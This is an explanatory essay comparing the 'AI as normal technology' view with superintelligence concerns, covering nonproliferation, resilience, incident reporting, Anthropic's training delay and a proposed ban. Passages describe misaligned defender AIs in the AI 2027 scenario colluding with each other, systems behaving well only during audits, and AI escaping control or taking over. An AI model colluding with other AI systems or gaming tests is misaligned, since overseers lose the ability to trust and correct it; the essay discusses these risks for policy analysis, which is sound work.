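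In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the related argument that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. For example, a war between great powers might not kill everyone, but it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Rivalry over AI could make such a war more likely and international cooperation harder, even if AI never reaches human level. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might reduce existential risks, so their paper doesn't show that AI increases total existential risk.

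Narayanan and Kapoor reject warnings of extinction by superintelligence, but in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they endorse Kasirzadeh's concept. As an example, they say that chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism. The consequences for society may not be clear for a long time.

If Kasirzadeh is even partly right, how AI is built and deployed affects existential risk. A regulator who stops companies from selling insecure household devices would also make a society-wide collapse slightly less likely. Not every present harm is existential, though. A biased mortgage model is worth fixing simply because it is unfair to the people it turns down.

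### Early decisions and divided researchers

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two concerns are also connected because early decisions about AI constrain later ones. Suppose a government buys AI systems that keep no records of what they do. Ten years later it will have no data on their failures, no inspectors who know how to investigate them, and suppliers with a financial reason to resist change. Conversely, an office that New York sets up to handle incident reports about today's models could later handle reports about far more capable ones.

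Bad rules can also last a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against classifying a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk, because its tasks range from deciding claims to reading scanned text. They also worry that laws that treat every system as either fully automated or not will discourage companies from developing better human oversight.

Researchers have found it hard to act on these connections. Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that people who study AI ethics and people who study AI safety despise each other like the rival Judean liberation groups in a Monty Python film. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the joke but finds the hostility less symmetrical than Aaronson implied, because nearly all the calls for the other side to step back come from the ethics side. Häggström works mostly on safety, and he acknowledges that the boundaries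 between the fields are loose.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) identifies the main real disagreement between the two groups as how likely AI that people cannot control is. Both groups worry about weak accountability and competition between companies, and think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. The article describes several attempts to bring the groups together, including a workshop at Stanford and informal sessions alongside two conferences in 2023. It omits some of its references and the names of people who helped because the subject was so sensitive.

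Research funding is one source of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they propose more funding for neglected questions, such as how criminals use AI. The AI Futures Project calls their description false, because papers on concerns like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The two sides are partly counting different things, since many people who study fairness don't call their work safety research. There could also be plenty of research on bias but very little on how criminals use AI.

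### Nonproliferation and resilience

The two views disagree most sharply about how to protect people from dangerous capabilities. One approach, nonproliferation, limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is attractive because governments would have fewer places to watch, and if only five companies could build a dangerous system, inspectors could visit them all.

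Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, built up through many separate defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar goal, which is to reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. For instance, a model that can write computer viruses will do less damage if hospitals update their software and keep backups. The backups help no matter which model or person wrote the virus.

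Nonproliferation gets harder as costs fall, because governments have to watch more and more people to enforce the same limit. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that the most advanced AI at any time keeps getting more expensive to train, but a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets rapidly cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that AI methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes $100 million of computing to create would take about $77,000 four years later, even if chips never got cheaper.

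Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Soil contains tiny amounts of uranium, so eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect.

Nonproliferation can also fail all at once, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can give them to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting the number of developers concentrates the market, so a flaw in one model may affect thousands of products built on it. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Under such restrictions, only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to study the most capable systems, and those companies would gain power over everyone else.

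Resilience can fail if defenders act too slowly. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find security flaws so that defenders can fix them before attackers find them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), a review of the project's public records counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws.

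Biological defence is slower still. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that software companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos could find and fix flaws quickly, whereas vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment need long preparation. Some of this work could start now. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen customers' orders, which would also make it harder for a terrorist without AI to obtain a dangerous virus.

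Resilience also assumes that people can recover. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become routine, so countries should compete for the benefits that remain after accident losses. In an invented example, one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion a year to accidents. Another starts two years later with the same yearly gains but loses only $20 billion a year. It catches up eight years after the first country started, then moves ahead. This is a good argument for resilience against accidents that a country survives, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no later years in which to catch up.

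### What if the defenders' AI is misaligned?

Many proposals for resilience rely on AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) recommends models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain attacks before people notice them. Such systems could be very useful against criminals, who can use AI to act faster than a human security team can respond.

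The AI Futures Project objects that this defence fails if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned system for protection from the other, but the two systems make a deal with each other. Giving more people access to AI would not help if all the available systems had the same fault.

This is a strong objection to relying on resilience against superintelligence, but not to resilience in general. Backups, DNA screening and disease monitoring don't require anyone to trust an advanced AI. The project also accepts that defence might work if some systems were misaligned and others weren't. That is a reason to avoid depending on a single developer, although different companies could still make the same mistake if they train their models in similar ways.

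The project also doubts that spreading AI more widely helps governments respond to surprises. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The few banks would be easier to command, but the failure of one would do more damage. A government's choice between concentrating AI and spreading it depends on whether it is more afraid of being unable to stop AI or of relying on a company that fails.

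### When should governments take extraordinary action?

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute that responded to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had praised their account of AI as a normal technology but asked what would follow if it was wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he concluded that AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation but did not say exactly what kind.

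They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary. It acts on harm that people expect but that has not yet happened, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to change the economy gradually, mainly because adoption is slow, but it acknowledges that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but a criminal can start using it the same day. The paper relies instead on defenders keeping up with attackers, as they have in software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders still came out ahead, partly because they had better access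 to their own systems.

The comparison gives reason for optimism about tools that people use to find flaws, but less about agents that may choose their own targets, as those that attacked Hugging Face did two months after the essay appeared.

The essay's historical examples show how governments can overreach. In the 1990s American officials treated encryption software as a dangerous export, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, and proposed a way for the government to read private messages. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Nuclear nonproliferation has also been costly, but inspectors had a physical material to control, enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equivalent, and fear that each failure to contain it would lead to demands for stricter controls.

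They think governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to work together. Restricting a few companies is simpler, and it satisfies people's sense of justice because those companies create the risk. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and audits. They predict that governments that don't invest in resilience will later be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

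This prediction soon gained some support. In early June, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, because it feared cyberattacks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The ban had all three features of an extraordinary intervention, and officials imposed it when they had few other options.

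Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that unpredictable bans of this kind could undermine incident reporting, which should worry both sides because nearly everyone supports such reporting. A company that discovers a dangerous biological capability in its own model may hesitate to tell a government that might shut the model down. Leicht and Phillips-Robins still expect some form of government review to be necessary in addition to resilience, and they want officials to develop tests for open-weight models in advance.

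The Knight Institute essay also says that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But without public money, schools, hospitals and small businesses would often have to pay for it. A government could reduce this unfairness by taxing AI companies to fund the defences.

The essay's main limitation is that it deals only with people misusing AI. Even if its argument against Thompson is entirely correct, it leaves open what to do about a system that nobody can control.

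### Using restrictions to gain time

As a compromise, Toner proposes using nonproliferation to gain time for resilience. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its widespread availability. During this period, the government knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can help potential victims prepare. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier.

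The lag between closed and open-weight models now leaves little time to prepare defences. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a country can't build a system for rapid vaccine production. Work on biological defences therefore has to start before anyone has demonstrated the danger, which makes good predictions especially valuable.

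Toner acknowledges that her strategy may fail if AI advances very fast, and that it is not a plan to prevent an AI takeover. She suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because a takeover sounds too strange. This confuses the argument, because a permanent ban on dangerous models is a poor defence against terrorists, while a short delay might be worthwhile to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

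The two views also conflict less over open models than they first seem to. The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving the big companies alone. It expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities well before open projects do, and would concentrate on regulating the companies and on treaties between countries. But if open models remain only a few months behind, controls on the companies alone would not contain a dangerous capability for long.

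The table compares the main proposals.

| Measure | Normal technology view | People worried about superintelligence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Support, because organisations can learn from each other's failures | Support, because reports may reveal misalignment early | In force in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Support, because companies should not be the only judges of their products | Support, though a capable system might behave well only during tests | Required in Illinois from 2028 |
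| Stronger cyber and biological defences | The main protection against misuse | Support, but doubt they would stop a superintelligence | Some private and public projects, but slow progress |
| Limits on open-weight models | Oppose, because limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power | Divided between delaying releases and regulating the leading companies first | The three state laws do not ban open models |
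| A pause in training | A compulsory pause needs unusually strong justification | Many support one, to gain time for safety research | Anthropic has delayed one training run |
| A ban on superintelligence | Oppose nonproliferation in general and doubt that such a system is near | Some call it the top priority, while others prefer a slowdown | A bill is before Congress but has not become law |

### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

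In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

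The AI Futures Project estimated in its December response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors don't have to follow its decision. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, but a delay at one company probably can't gain the world much time.

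The six-week delay could still help if Anthropic uses the time well. Better security would make the next model harder to steal, and holding back releases gives defenders more time. A voluntary delay also avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting other people's freedom. But a company can end it at any time, so people who think AI is close to escaping control have reason to want a stronger measure.

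### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

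The argument for a ban is that if people could not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, they have to prevent anyone from building one. Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Canadian members of parliament that the most important thing was to stop its development completely, according to the record at openparliament.ca. He pointed out that companies openly advertise superintelligence as their goal, so governments already know which companies are trying to build it.

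An essay in Persuasion replies that a treaty banning superintelligence could block useful defences. AI might help somebody design a deadly virus, but it might also help scientists develop a vaccine against every virus of that kind. This is a better argument against stopping all advanced AI than against banning superintelligence, because a specialised system might design the vaccine without being better than people at everything else. The argument applies to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI more broadly.

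Not all opponents of a ban share Narayanan and Kapoor's dislike of restrictions. The Persuasion essay proposes that independent experts test and approve at least the more powerful systems. The Knight Institute essay warns that this kind of licensing, which requires approval before release, could lead to government control over research.

The bill would restrict companies before harm occurs, as the June ban on Mythos did, but it would go through the normal legislative process. Legislators would have to debate it, and voters who disliked the result could vote them out. This answers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, but not their doubts about enforcement.

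Writing the ban would be difficult because no test shows when a system is about to become superintelligent. A broad list of precursor traits would cover useful systems that already exist, while a narrow one might miss a dangerous system. Casar's alternative has a similar problem. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a law would have to say how much of the research AI may do before it counts as building its own successor.

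An American law also wouldn't stop developers in other countries. Leading Chinese models are only months behind, so American companies could lose their lead soon after they stopped. A ban would therefore need an agreement with at least China, and a way for each government to check that the other was complying. Checking would be easier than tracking every copy of an older model, because companies now train the most advanced models on huge computing clusters. Toner considers chip controls more realistic for this purpose than for keeping AI away from terrorists. Toner also thinks features built into the chips might one day help verify an agreement, though they need much more technical work.
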